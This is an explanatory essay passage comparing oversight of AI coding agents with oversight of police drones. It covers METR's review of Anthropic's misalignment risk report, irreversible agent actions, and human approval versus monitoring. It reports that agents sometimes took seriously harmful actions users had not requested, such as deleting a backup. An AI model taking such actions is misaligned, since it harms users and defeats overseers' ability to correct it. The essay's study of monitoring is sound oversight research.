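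A clean record can also reflect conditions that won't last. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." If METR is right, a good record with today's models is weak evidence that the same safeguards will be enough for more capable ones.

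The US Department of Transportation cited 48,000 drone test flights to support wider use, much as Anthropic cited the attack test. There is good evidence for this parallel, but it is much less certain whether the records justified the decisions.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case would require the company to explain why past results still apply. Full safety cases are still a goal, which OpenAI describes as "an aspirational north star."

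### Where drones and agents differ

A police drone does a narrow physical job. It flies to an address and films, and an auditor who watches the video can usually tell whether the flight was useful. An AI agent may repair a website and then analyze a company's finances. A spreadsheet from the financial analysis could look correct and still contain a mistake, and finding it may take as much expertise as doing the analysis. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings come mostly from software development, where people can test the results, and may not apply to other fields.

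Drone pilots also work under an outside regulator. Kai chooses how many agents to run, but the FAA limits how many drones a Las Vegas pilot may fly at once. Although the FAA's waivers have gaps, a police department can't raise that limit just because it is short of staff.

AI agents also have some advantages for oversight. A computer can record every command and restore an earlier version of a file, whereas nobody can undo a drone's filming of a backyard. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But agents act often, and at that rate, 500 actions would include about four that nobody could undo.

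The record suggests requiring human approval mainly for irreversible actions and relying on logs and backups for the rest. This approach would work less well for drones, because launching one toward a frightened person can do harm before anyone recalls it. It also depends on someone recognizing which actions are irreversible. For example, a deleted file can easily be restored from a backup, but not if the agent deleted the backup an hour earlier.

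### When fewer approvals could mean better oversight

Anthropic argues that it is too early to require people to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It focuses instead on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. This argument is strong because if a developer catches one dangerous command in 20 after a long session, another hundred harmless requests are unlikely to help.

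Some results from real use support this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks the company's staff gave it doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company later examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

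The benefit depends on what people do with the attention they save. A developer who no longer approves each command could use the time to examine the plan and test the result, or open three more agent sessions. In Skydio's staffing model for multi-drone flying, the department puts fewer pilots on duty instead of giving each pilot more time per call.

A randomized trial could show whether supervision works better than step-by-step approval. Researchers would assign developers working on their own projects to one of three arrangements: approving every action, relying on the automated check alone, or using the check and reviewing plans and the few actions it flags as doubtful. They would plant dangerous steps, including some the check is known to miss, and count how many got through. Anthropic's experiment compared the first two arrangements using paid testers. The third, which defenders of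 supervision have in mind, still needs testing.

The trial should also vary how many agents each person runs and record whether people interrupt at the right moments. Suppose 20 of 1,000 turns go wrong and a developer interrupts 90. Interrupting at random would catch about two of the 20, so a developer who caught only three would mostly be stopping the agent for other reasons. Catching 15 would show that the developer was paying attention to the cases that matter. Police auditors could score pilots' decisions to recall drones in the same way.
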